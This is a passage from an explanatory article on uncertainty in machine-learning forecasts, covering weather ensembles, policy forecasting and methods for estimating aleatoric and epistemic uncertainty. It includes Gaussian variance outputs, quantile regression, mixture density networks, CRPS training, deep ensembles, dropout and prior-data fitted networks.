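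The ensemble provides probabilities, but its average forecast also has an 11.0% lower error than the original model's across all variables and days. That better single forecast would have raised the value even without the probabilities. Results at weather stations help separate the two effects. For temperature one day ahead, the average forecast was no more accurate than the original model's, yet the ensemble's peak REV was about 0.7, against 0.47 for the original. At about 30 Pacific stations, the average temperature forecast was up to 13% worse than the original's on days two to four, but the ensemble still had more value. These results suggest that the probabilities add value themselves, at least for temperature. For extreme winds at stations, the gain was small after the first few days.

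The baseline was also weak, because Almeida and colleagues treated the original forecast as a certain yes or no. Squared-error training pulls predictions towards the average, so a good long-range forecast rarely reaches the top tenth of outcomes. Suppose forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and the forecasts have the spread that minimises squared error. The forecasts would then reach the top tenth of outcomes on about one day in 200. A user with a C/L of 0.1 who waited for such a forecast would get a REV of about 0.03. If she instead acted whenever the forecast was more than 0.17 standard deviations of the outcome above average, her REV would be about 0.40. The spread in this example never changes, so the whole gain comes from knowing how large it is and choosing the right cutoff. Some of the gap between 0.07 and 0.32 may also come from the choice of cutoff.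 A fairer test would have let users choose a cutoff for the original model, or added past errors to its forecasts to give a range of possible outcomes.

The new system's score for whole distributions was still worse than that of ECMWF's operational ensemble, by 71% one day ahead and by 9% to 17% ten days ahead. The new system works on a coarse grid and uses far fewer observations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the team added uncertainty.

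The randomness enters in both the encoder and the processor, so the team could divide the ensemble's variance between them. The encoder contributed 13% on day one and 4% on day ten, and the processor contributed the rest. To check the division, they withheld data from an important satellite instrument. As they intended, the encoder's variance responded to the missing observations, rising by 66% to 84% over the first four days, while the processor's changed by at most about 10%.

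They treat the encoder's part as approximately aleatoric and the processor's as approximately epistemic, but they say this interprets the model's components and does not recover the true kinds of uncertainty. When they trained the processor on starting states without random noise, the encoder's share on day one rose from 14% to 25%, so the processor's share had included some uncertainty about the observations. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate, but the 5% rate does not, because they fixed it in advance.

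### Economic value of other probabilistic models

GenCast is one of several newer systems trained from the start to generate possible futures. Price and colleagues compared it with ECMWF's ensemble. For heat in the top 0.01% for the place and season, GenCast's REV one day ahead was 1.9 times the ensemble's for a user with a C/L of 0.05. For tropical cyclones and a C/L of 0.01, GenCast's REV was 11% higher one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five. Both systems issue probabilities, so these gains measure the value of better probabilities rather than the value of moving from a single forecast to a distribution.

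Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) report in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that FGN, a later Google DeepMind model, matched GenCast on extreme heat and did better on extreme wind and cyclone tracks. Rauba and colleagues, whose company Salient makes GEM-2, found that GEM-2 had more value than the ECMWF ensemble for most variables but less than FGN one and two weeks ahead, especially for wind and rain. Forecasts of extreme rain and wind had little value for users with ratios below 0.01, who need reliable estimates of very small probabilities. A 50-member ensemble cannot distinguish a chance of 1 in 200 from a chance of 1 in 1,000 without further modelling.

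Relative economic value (REV) estimates potential value. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR notes that a real user must choose a cutoff from past forecasts, and may gain less if conditions change or the past sample is small. An average over users can also mislead. For heavy rain, Richardson found that ECMWF's ensemble had a value of 0.06 averaged over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1, but about 0.6 for the users it served best, who had low ratios.

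### Policy forecasts and "incredible certitude"

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days, but governments often act on forecasts that nobody can check this way, such as the effect of a new tax or the damage from a century of warming. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that policy analysts routinely give exact predictions based on weak assumptions, which he calls "incredible certitude". Some repeat a conventional prediction that everyone accepts without good evidence. Others publish predictions that contradict one another, each certain given its own assumptions, or choose assumptions to reach a conclusion they already favour. He also includes unjustified extrapolation, logical errors and exaggerated media reports.

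Manski argues that incentives tempt researchers to assume more than they can defend, because scientists win recognition for strong, novel findings and the public prefers simple analyses with clear recommendations. Many researchers also believe that a scientist should pick one of the hypotheses that fit the data, often the simplest. Manski objects that no one has shown this leads to good decisions. He would rather report the range of outcomes that the data and credible assumptions allow, even if it is wide.

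Climate forecasts are one of Manski's main examples. Climate models differ in how they represent processes such as cloud formation. Modellers usually combine the models' results into one forecast, often a simple average, partly because they believe policymakers need a single number. In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) argues that there is no compelling reason to weight every model equally, and cites a report by the UN's climate panel that found no universal, robust weighting method. Averaging the forecasts also hides their spread, which affects the estimated cost. If damage equals the square of warming and two models predict 2°C and 4°C, the average damage is 10 units, but the damage at the average warming is 9.

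Manski makes a related criticism of two American reports from 2025. The National Academies concluded that greenhouse gas emissions endanger the public, but did not estimate the size of the damage or the cost of cutting emissions. A report for the Department of Energy emphasised the cost of cuts and played down the damage. Neither report gives policymakers the quantities they need to compare a moderate policy with an aggressive one. Manski acknowledges that the Academies' committee was asked only a yes/no question, which partly explains what its report left out.

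Manski and two colleagues proposed choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret when no one can defend a single set of probabilities. Regret is the difference between the expected cost of an action and that of the best action under the true probabilities. Suppose three models put tonight's chance of frost at 5%, 10% and 40%, and the grower cannot say which is right. The average is about 18%, just below her 20% threshold, so she would do nothing if she relied on it. Her maximum regret is 1,500 if she protects (when the true chance is 5%) and 2,000 if she does nothing (when it is 40%), so this rule favors protecting.

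The rule avoids weighting the models, but its answer depends only on the extremes. Ten more models that all put the chance at 10% would not change the answer, even if the grower thought their agreement was good evidence. Because one poor model at the edge of the range could change it, someone still has to decide which models are credible enough to include.

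## How is aleatoric uncertainty modelled explicitly?

A forecaster can use the errors of past forecasts to add a spread to a point forecast, but if she pools all the errors, every forecast gets the same spread. Outcome noise is heteroscedastic when its size depends on the input, as when rain is harder to forecast in one town than in another. A model can learn how the noise varies with the input from ordinary training cases, even though each case has only one outcome and the spread is never observed.

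### A network with two outputs

Squared error already implies an assumption about noise. *Halo* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, explains that minimising squared error is equivalent to assuming that outcomes follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with the same variance at every input, and then choosing the predictions that make the observed outcomes most probable. In 1994, Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, dropped the assumption of constant variance. Their network has one output for the mean μ and another for the variance σ², and both depend on x. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability density that this Gaussian gives the true outcome. Apart from a constant, that is

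(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term falls as σ grows, and the second rises. If an outcome is 2 away from the predicted mean, the loss is 2.00 at σ = 1, 1.19 at σ = 2 and 1.51 at σ = 4. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, which here means σ = 2.

A single error is not enough to estimate the spread well. But a network gives similar inputs similar outputs, so unless it is large enough to memorise the data, it can't fit a separate σ to every case. The training loss is lowest when it sets σ² to the average squared error among similar cases, which is an estimate of their variance. The method therefore needs no "uncertainty labels", as Kendall and Gal point out. In practice, their network outputs log σ², which can take any value and avoids a division by zero.

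Nix and Weigend tested the method on an artificial curve whose noise varied along its length, with 1,000 training cases and 100,000 new ones. Of the new outcomes, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% of a normal distribution. Training with the new loss also improved the predicted mean. It removed about three-quarters of the avoidable squared error left by ordinary training, because outliers from the noisy stretch no longer pulled the fitted curve away from the quiet one. *Halo* likewise reports that modelling the variance can improve a forecast even for people who only want the point estimate.

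### Why hard cases can stay badly fitted

Training changes μ in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is (μ − y)/σ². Dividing by σ² gives cases with high predicted variance less influence, which is sensible if they really are noisy. But early in training, an error can be large because the network hasn't yet learned the pattern.

Suppose the network's error is 0.1 on one case and 2 on another, and σ equals the error in each case. The slope of the loss with respect to the predicted mean is 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the first case and 2/4 = 0.5 for the second, so the well-fitted case has 20 times as much influence on the next update, whereas under squared error the badly fitted case would have 20 times as much. Training with the Gaussian loss therefore keeps improving predictions that are already accurate, while a large σ accounts for the errors in the others.

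In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine wave with almost no noise. With squared error, the network found the best fit within 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian loss it had not found it after 10 million. The Gaussian loss first led the network to fit roughly a straight line with a wide σ, then to follow the wave from one end. As σ shrank there, cases in the rest of the wave came to count about a hundredth as much as they would have under equal weighting. In an experiment on predicting the motion of a sliding object, the cases that the network treated as noisy were the most important ones, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions.

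Nix and Weigend had already described the problem and proposed training in three phases. The network first learns the mean by minimizing squared error on half the data. It then learns the variance from its squared errors on the other half, with the mean held fixed. In the last phase, it learns the mean and variance together on the full loss.

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a simpler repair, the β-weighted loss. It multiplies each case's loss by σ^(2β), treating that factor as a constant when computing slopes, so the slope for the mean becomes

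(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β)

Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and β = 1 gives the same slope for the mean as squared error. At β = 0.5, which the team recommends as a starting point, both cases in the example above have a slope of 1. On the sliding-object task, this setting cut the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as squared error's 0.0068. On 12 standard data sets, however, squared error was the most accurate method or statistically tied for most accurate on all 12, compared with seven for the β = 0.5 loss and five for the original loss.

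### Later repairs

"Faithful" regression, a comparison method in *CAAL* (2026), trains the mean on squared error and prevents the variance part of the loss from changing anything the mean depends on. The predicted mean is then as good as with ordinary training, but the network may discard information needed to predict the variance. If one input determines the average outcome and another affects only the scatter, training the network only to predict the average does nothing to preserve information about the second input.

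Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, compared these methods on large modern networks and found a different problem more serious. A large network can fit every training outcome exactly, noise included. Its training errors then go to zero, and so does σ, so the network predicts almost no variance for new cases even though its errors on them are of ordinary size. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) analyses this kind of overfitting theoretically. Jordahn and colleagues found that the collapsed variances often still ranked cases correctly, and that multiplying them all by one factor, estimated from cases not used in training, restored the right scale.

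With that correction, they hardly saw the older failure. All the methods predicted the mean about equally well if training continued until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the Gaussian loss was lowest on held-out data, which can be too soon for the mean. Early stopping can't explain the sine wave, which was still badly fitted after 10 million updates, but Seitzer and colleagues also found that larger networks tended to fit it better, so network size may account for some of the disagreement. However, *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), which deals with data where some outcome values are rare, again traces poor predictions of the mean to the division by σ² and proposes decoupled training.

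Jordahn and colleagues' method is close to the second phase of Nix and Weigend's. They train a network to predict the mean, freeze it, and fit linear predictors of the variance to held-out cases, using information from several of the network's layers. As few as 200 held-out cases were enough for the method to beat the others on one molecular task. It performed worse than the β-weighted loss on house prices, but otherwise did about as well as its competitors or better.

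The main advantage of adding variances to a trained model is that the original model does not have to be retrained. Adding them to two chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules raised the probability density at the true energies about fivefold on average (geometric mean), compared with using one constant variance for all molecules. This is now the obvious method to try first for a large existing model. The β-weighted loss remains a reasonable choice for a smaller network trained from scratch.

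### Quantile regression

A mean and a variance describe a bell curve, but rainfall, hospital stays and incomes are lopsided. Quantile regression predicts percentiles directly without assuming any shape. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, explain that it minimises absolute errors with different weights for outcomes above and below the prediction. For the quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile), a prediction q has the loss

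τ(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below it

The pinball loss trains a model to predict q, the quantile of the outcome at a chosen level τ. At τ = 0.9, a prediction of 10 has a loss of 4.5 if the outcome is 15 and 0.5 if it is 5. Raising q slightly reduces the loss by τ per unit for every outcome above q and increases it by 1 − τ per unit for every outcome below. These effects balance when a share τ of outcomes lies below q, which is the definition of the quantile. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and q is the median.

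The pinball loss is also proportional to the cost of ordering the wrong amount of stock. The baker loses 3 for each missing loaf and 1 for each unsold one, which is four times the pinball loss at τ = 0.75. A network trained with that loss on his past sales would output the number of loaves to bake, without calculating it separately from a distribution.

Predicting several quantiles can describe a whole distribution, but if each quantile has its own network, they may cross, so that the predicted 90th percentile is lower than the 75th. This would imply negative probabilities, as *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) notes. One solution, used in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026), is to train a single network to output all the quantiles and add a penalty whenever a lower one exceeds a higher one.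 Another is to build the network so that crossing is impossible. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) compares three networks of this type with a method that trains one network per quantile. The best of the three had lower pinball loss than that method in 26 of 27 settings.

Quantile regression takes little compute and makes few assumptions, but it needs data near the quantile of interest. With 1,000 training cases, only about ten outcomes lie above the 99th percentile, and the model has to learn from those ten how that percentile varies with the inputs. The method also predicts quantiles for only one variable at a time, so it can estimate the 90th percentile of rainfall in each of two towns but not the chance of heavy rain in both on the same day.

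### Mixture density networks

A single Gaussian fits poorly when outcomes cluster around several values. The storm that brings 40 mm of rain with probability 0.4 and otherwise misses the town has a mean of 16 mm and a standard deviation of 19.6 mm. A Gaussian with those values is highest at 16 mm, an amount that never falls, and assigns a 21% probability to negative rainfall. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes such a prediction as unnecessarily uncertain because it spreads out to cover all the peaks.

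Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, replaced the single Gaussian with a weighted sum of several. The network predicts the weight, centre and width of each one from the inputs:

p(y|x) = π₁(x) N(y; μ₁(x), σ₁²(x)) + … + π_m(x) N(y; μ_m(x), σ_m²(x))

Here N(y; μ, σ²) is the Gaussian density at y, and the weights π are positive and add up to 1. For a single outcome, a network with three components has nine outputs instead of two. Two narrow components, one near 0 mm with weight 0.6 and one near 40 mm with weight 0.4, would describe the storm well. With enough components, a mixture can approximate any density.

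In one of Bishop's examples, two settings of a robot arm's joints can put the hand in the same place. The average of the two settings generally puts it somewhere else, so a network trained on squared error fails because it learns to predict the average. Particle physicists have a similar problem with neutrinos, which escape their detectors. The equations they use to infer a neutrino's momentum along the beam can have two solutions, and *Mixture Density Networks for Neutrino Reconstruction at Hadron Colliders* (2026) uses a mixture to represent both.

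Mixtures are harder to train than single Gaussians. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, report that training with the standard loss converges slowly and often leaves one wide component covering several peaks that should have separate components. Their method rescales each component's updates. For the centres, this cancels the division by σ² that also causes trouble for a single Gaussian, and gives larger updates to components with small weights. Training converged up to ten times faster, with almost no extra computation per step.

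### Class probabilities and disagreeing annotators

Class probabilities, like the probability of a yes/no outcome, already describe the scatter, so a classifier needs no added variance. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the correct class. Bishop shows that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the outputs approach the true share of each class among cases with the same inputs, even though every training label names a single class.

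When several people label the same case, developers can train on the share of people who chose each label. Suppose seven of ten radiologists see a fracture in an X-ray, and the model gives a fracture probability p. The cross-entropy is then −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. Training on the majority label would push p towards 1 and discard the disagreement. Training on one radiologist's label per image would also lead to p ≈ 0.7 if the data contained many similar images, so multiple labels are most useful when similar cases are scarce. They cost more to collect, and the shares reflect the image's ambiguity only if the radiologists are competent and careful. The model also learns to predict what radiologists would say, which may differ from the chance that the bone is broken.

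Kendall and Gal proposed a way to make classifiers less sensitive to wrong labels. Their network predicts a score for each class and a variance for that score. It repeatedly adds random noise with that variance to the scores, converts each noisy set into probabilities and averages the results. In a two-class problem, a gap of 4 between the scores gives the higher class a probability of 0.98. If the gap has noise with a standard deviation of 4, the average probability is about 0.82. The loss for a case with the wrong label then falls from about 4.0 to 1.7, so wrong labels affect training less where the network has learned to predict high variance. The method adds little computation because only the last calculation is repeated.

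### The continuous ranked probability score

A weather map has millions of values that depend on one another, far too many for a list of quantiles or a manageable mixture distribution to describe. The usual solution is a generative model, which draws possible outcomes at random. To estimate the probability of an event, a user can generate many maps and count how often it happens.

Training such a model requires a loss that compares a set of samples with the single outcome that occurred. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, then

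CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. A lower score is better. The first term on the right is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. For a point forecast there is no spread, and the CRPS is the absolute error. It also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all values of τ, so a low CRPS requires good quantiles at every level.

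For the storm, forecasting the mean, 16 mm, gives an average CRPS of 19.2 mm. Forecasting the median, 0 mm, gives 16 mm, and forecasting the true distribution gives 9.6 mm. No forecast has a lower average CRPS than the true distribution, because the CRPS is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes.

### Turning noise into samples

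A network becomes a generative model if it receives random numbers along with its inputs. The training procedure runs the network twice on the same inputs with different random numbers, which gives two forecasts, x₁ and x₂. A version of the CRPS corrected for small samples, the "fair" CRPS, then becomes

½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The loss is zero if the outcome y lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance from y to the nearer one. If the random numbers had no effect, the forecasts would be identical and the loss would be the absolute error, so the network's best forecast would be the median. Making the forecasts differ lowers the loss when they land on either side of the outcome. Too much spread raises it, because the draws are independent and would often land on the same side, far from the outcome. The average loss is lowest when the forecasts have the same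 distribution as the outcomes.

Alet and colleagues trained their weather model, FGN (functional generative network), this way. Each run receives 32 random numbers, which adjust calculations throughout the network and determine all the variation in a map of 87 million values. On average, FGN's CRPS was 6.5% lower than GenCast's. The team trained four separate networks, each taking about 490 days of computing on Google's AI chips, and combined them to represent uncertainty about the model itself.

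FGN's loss scores each location separately, so a model could score well without producing realistic maps. Suppose the storm hits either both of two neighbouring towns or neither. A model that drew each town's weather independently would have the same CRPS in each town as a correct one, but would give a 16% chance of rain in both towns, when the true chance is 40%. FGN largely avoided this problem. Its CRPS for averages over whole regions was 8.7% lower than GenCast's, although GenCast trains explicitly on whole maps. Alet and colleagues speculate that with only 32 random numbers for the whole planet, the easiest way to get every location right is to learn how locations vary together, but they have no guarantee that this works elsewhere. Some of FGN's maps contained faint honeycomb patterns, and one trained network produced unstable forecasts until the team replaced it.

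Bonev and colleagues at NVIDIA used the training loss as well as the network's structure to make the weather at nearby places vary together. Their model, FourCastNet 3, receives random patterns that vary smoothly over the globe and over time. Its loss adds a CRPS for the strength of weather patterns at each wavelength to the CRPS for each location. The added term penalises the excess small-scale variation that would appear if neighbouring towns had independent weather. The model's maps kept realistic detail for up to 60 days.

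That took more computing during training, with 16 forecasts per case instead of two. The largest stage ran for 78 hours on 1,024 graphics processors. Once trained, the model produces a 15-day forecast in a minute on one processor, about 8 times faster than GenCast and 60 times faster than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, though the hardware and resolution differ. FourCastNet 3 nearly matched GenCast's accuracy. The spread of its forecasts was slightly too wide on the first day, then somewhat too narrow, and later close to correct.

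GenCast is slower because it is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a map over many steps and runs the network at each one. Training minimises squared error at each step, but this does not blur the final map. At the start the network can only predict the average of the possible maps. As the steps continue, the partly formed map comes to resemble one possibility more than the others, and the average of the maps still consistent with it becomes sharper. Zhou and colleagues report that generating a sample this way can be orders of magnitude slower than running a network once. They tested a variant that starts from the current state of the system instead of noise, since the next state is usually similar. This variant had the best CRPS in all three of their fluid and climate simulations.

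### Which method suits which task

| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Outcomes roughly follow a bell curve | One extra output, and held-out cases to set the scale | One outcome with a single peak, or a large model that already exists |
| Quantile regression | No particular shape | Many cases for extreme quantiles | Lopsided outcomes, or a decision that needs one quantile |
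| Mixture density network | A few peaks can describe the outcomes | Harder training | Several distinct outcomes, such as two positions of a robot arm |
| Class probabilities | Labels reflect the outcome of interest | None beyond ordinary training, unless several people label each case | Yes/no outcomes and categories |
| Noise and CRPS | The network's structure or an added loss links the outputs | Several forecasts per training case | Many linked outcomes that users need quickly |
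| Diffusion and similar models | Many small steps can turn noise into outcomes | Many network runs per sample | Many linked outcomes, when speed matters less |

The fruit grower needs to know the chance that the temperature falls below zero, so any method that describes the distribution of a single number would work, and a mean and a variance would probably be enough. A planner who has to send rescue teams to several towns needs whole maps, because the number of teams depends on how many towns flood at once.

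### When a model's own error looks like noise

All these methods learn the spread by comparing outcomes with the model's predictions, so they share a weakness. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that if a model's mean is systematically wrong, the error ends up in its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. At each x, the learned variance tends towards the average squared difference between the outcome and the predicted mean. This equals the variance of the outcomes (irreducible error) plus the square of the model's own error (learning error). If the true standard deviation is 1 and the mean is off by 2, the learned variance approaches 1 + 4 = 5, a standard deviation of about 2.2. The loss does not separate the two terms, because outcomes can be equally scattered around the predicted mean whether the network has missed a real pattern or the variation is pure chance.

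Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth and noisy on the right. They trained ten networks, each predicting a mean and a variance, with regularisation, which favours simpler functions. The networks failed to fit the oscillations and predicted large aleatoric uncertainty on the left, despite the low noise there. Their predictions were also similar, so the disagreement between them, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, was low where the model was most wrong. The researchers found the same pattern in a real data set and with other methods.

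Nix and Weigend had seen the same problem in measurements of a laser. The only known noise was rounding error of at most 0.5, but their network predicted standard deviations of up to 6.92. They recognised that most of this was the model's error and used it to show where the model was poor. Jordahn and colleagues' use of held-out cases keeps a network from understating the variance when it has memorised its training data, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the errors on held-out cases still include errors in the predicted mean.

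Someone who only needs to know how far outcomes may fall from the prediction should want the uncertainty estimate to include the model's error. The estimate does harm when people read it as irreducible and stop looking for a better model. Suppose a disease affects everyone who has exactly one of two independent genetic markers, each present in half the population. A classifier that adds up a separate score for each marker can do no better than give everyone a 50% risk. Half of the patients get the disease, so this forecast is perfectly calibrated and the disease appears random, even though a classifier that could combine the markers would be right every time.

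Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. In the marker example, a doctor who knew how the disease worked would spot the error, as would anyone who compared the classifier with a more flexible one. If neither check is possible, a learned variance that fits held-out cases well is best read as an upper limit on the aleatoric uncertainty.

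## How is epistemic uncertainty estimated?

A learned variance mixes outcome noise with the model's own error. To estimate how large that error may be, most methods keep several models that fit the training data and measure how much their predictions for a new case differ. When equally good models make different predictions, some of them must be wrong, and more data could show which. More data would probably change the prediction little if every model that fits the training data makes about the same one.

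### Bayesian averaging

The Bayesian method gives each candidate model a probability and updates it with evidence. Suppose an observer repeatedly rolls either the red die or the white one without seeing its colour. She starts by giving each die a probability of 1/2, her prior. Her first roll is a six. The red die had a 0.5 chance of producing a six and the white die 0.1, so red is now five times as likely as white, with probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6. Her probability of another six is the weighted average 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1, about 0.43, up from 0.30.

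For a model with parameters θ and training data D, the same calculation is

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

where p(θ|D), the posterior, is the probability of each parameter setting given the data. Jiménez and colleagues point out that many other methods also produce a distribution over predictive distributions, though they arrive at it differently.

### Splitting the total uncertainty

The usual source for the two standard decompositions is *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). For numerical outcomes, the law of total variance gives

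Var(Y|x, D) = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first term on the right is the aleatoric estimate and the second is the epistemic estimate. Before the first roll, the aleatoric part is 0.17 and the epistemic part is 0.04, which is the amount that seeing the colour would remove. After the roll comes up six, they are 0.223 and 0.022. The observer knows more about the die, but her total variance has risen from 0.21 to 0.246 because she is probably holding the die whose rolls are harder to predict.

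The fruit grower's forecast of +1°C with a standard deviation of 2°C could come from two networks that predict 0°C and 2°C, each with a variance of 3. Their means have a variance of 1, which added to 3 gives a total variance of 4. Better training could at most remove the disagreement between the networks, which would lower the standard deviation to about 1.7°C.

For classes, the usual measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a fair coin. The decomposition is

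entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much we would learn from the outcome, on average, about which ensemble member is right. The table shows three pairs of classifiers with the same average prediction.

| Predictions of the two members | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
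|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

If both ensemble members predict 50/50, the outcome cannot favour either one, so the whole bit of uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one is certain of the first class and the other of the second, a single outcome shows which is right, so the whole bit counts as epistemic. Critics dispute whether the two terms should be called aleatoric and epistemic.

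*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) relates disagreement to regret, a prediction's extra loss over the best possible one. In an exact Bayesian model, the variance of the members' means equals the expected regret under squared error, and mutual information equals the expected regret under log loss. But this expectation covers only the errors that the model's candidates allow. If the observer's die landed on six with probability 0.3, she would eventually become almost certain that it was the red one. Her epistemic variance would fall to nearly zero, although her prediction of 0.5 would be off by 0.2.

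### Bayesian neural networks

No one can calculate the exact posterior for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws parameter settings by simulating a particle that moves over a landscape whose lowest points are the most probable settings. With enough draws, the result approaches the exact posterior, but each draw requires several passes over the full training set (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*). Variational inference needs less computation because it trains a simple distribution, often a separate bell curve for each parameter, to resemble the posterior. Using separate bell curves doubles the number of parameters, and the simple distribution often covers only one of many regions of good settings.

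Either way, the user must choose a prior over the network's weights, which have no obvious meaning. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty in these networks is highly sensitive to the prior.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble avoids computing a posterior. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training five copies of a network on all the data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of cases, and averaging their predictive distributions. Training each copy on a random resample of the data, as is common with decision trees, made the results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases.

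Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one, though they can run in parallel. Each network should predict a variance as well as a mean. On 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, the spread of five networks that predicted only means was a poorer estimate of the uncertainty, partly because such a spread leaves out the noise.

All the members of an ordinary ensemble learn from the same cases. If 100 training rolls of a die happen to include too many sixes, every member will overestimate the chance of a six. To measure this missing uncertainty, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 data sets from a known curve and trained ten networks on each. The variation among those 200 networks included the effects of both the random start and the particular training cases, while an ordinary ensemble of ten captured only the effect of the random start. Other methods, including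 ensembles trained on resampled data, also gave estimates that were too low, so the team advises treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, which reduces memorisation of the training data. Developers normally turn it off when the network makes predictions. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on and ran the network many times on the same input, using the mean of the results as the prediction and their spread to estimate uncertainty. They showed that this approximates Bayesian inference in a related model. The method works on any network already trained with dropout, and the repeated runs are the only extra computation.

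Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and had them predict far beyond the training period. With dropout off during prediction, the network gave an implausible value and no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, the value was still implausible, but the spread around it was large. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted the Bayesian interpretation. They argued that the true posterior depends on the data, while developers often fix the dropout rate in advance. The probabilistic version of Aardvark Weather, for example, uses a fixed rate.

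### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over distributions in one run. It gives each class a positive number α, and the predicted probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the α values. This sum measures the evidence. With two classes, α values of (1, 1) mean that every probability of the first class from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and (50, 50) means that this probability is almost certainly near 1/2. Both give a predicted probability of 50%. One common epistemic score, the number of classes divided by the sum, is 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

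An observer who starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior and sees ten heads updates to Beta(11, 1) by counting the tosses. An evidential network has to learn its totals from ordinary labels, which don't indicate how much evidence there is. Its training loss penalizes evidence for the wrong classes, and the totals depend strongly on the weight of that penalty. Haußmann and colleagues note that the resulting "epistemic" uncertainty may not vanish even with unlimited data. An evidential network needs about as much compute as an ordinary one, which explains much of its appeal.

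### Predictors that learn in context

A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained in advance to approximate Bayesian averaging. The prior is a program that generates artificial data sets. Developers train the network with log loss to predict a hidden outcome in each data set from the remaining cases. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, the network minimizes its expected loss by returning the exact Bayesian prediction for that prior. Given a real data set and a new case, the trained network produces a predictive distribution in one run, with no further training. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) reported that this was orders of magnitude faster than sampling and variational methods.

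The main computation is therefore a single round of pretraining. Each use also takes computation that grows with the square of the number of training rows, although recent versions of TabPFN, a model of this kind, can store the processed rows and reuse them (*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026).

In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) compared prior-data fitted networks with long sampling runs on a prior simple enough to sample from, and found a small gap. But separately pretrained copies of the network still disagreed on real data, and averaging up to eight of them consistently improved the predictions.

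The predictive distribution of these networks gives only the total uncertainty. Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026) show in *Decoupled PFNs* that the aleatoric and epistemic parts cannot be recovered from it, because a bell curve with variance 4 is the same whether the noise contributes 1 or 3. The program that generates the artificial cases has the noise-free value and noise level of each one, so they train one output to predict the value and another to predict the noise level. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) leaves TabPFN unchanged and runs it on growing portions of the training rows, in random order. It estimates the epistemic part from the resulting sequence of predictions, which takes many extra runs.

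### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that someone who has to act on a prediction immediately may not care where its uncertainty comes from. The source matters more to someone who can decline to predict or can collect more data. Epistemic estimates are commonly used to flag inputs unlike the training data.

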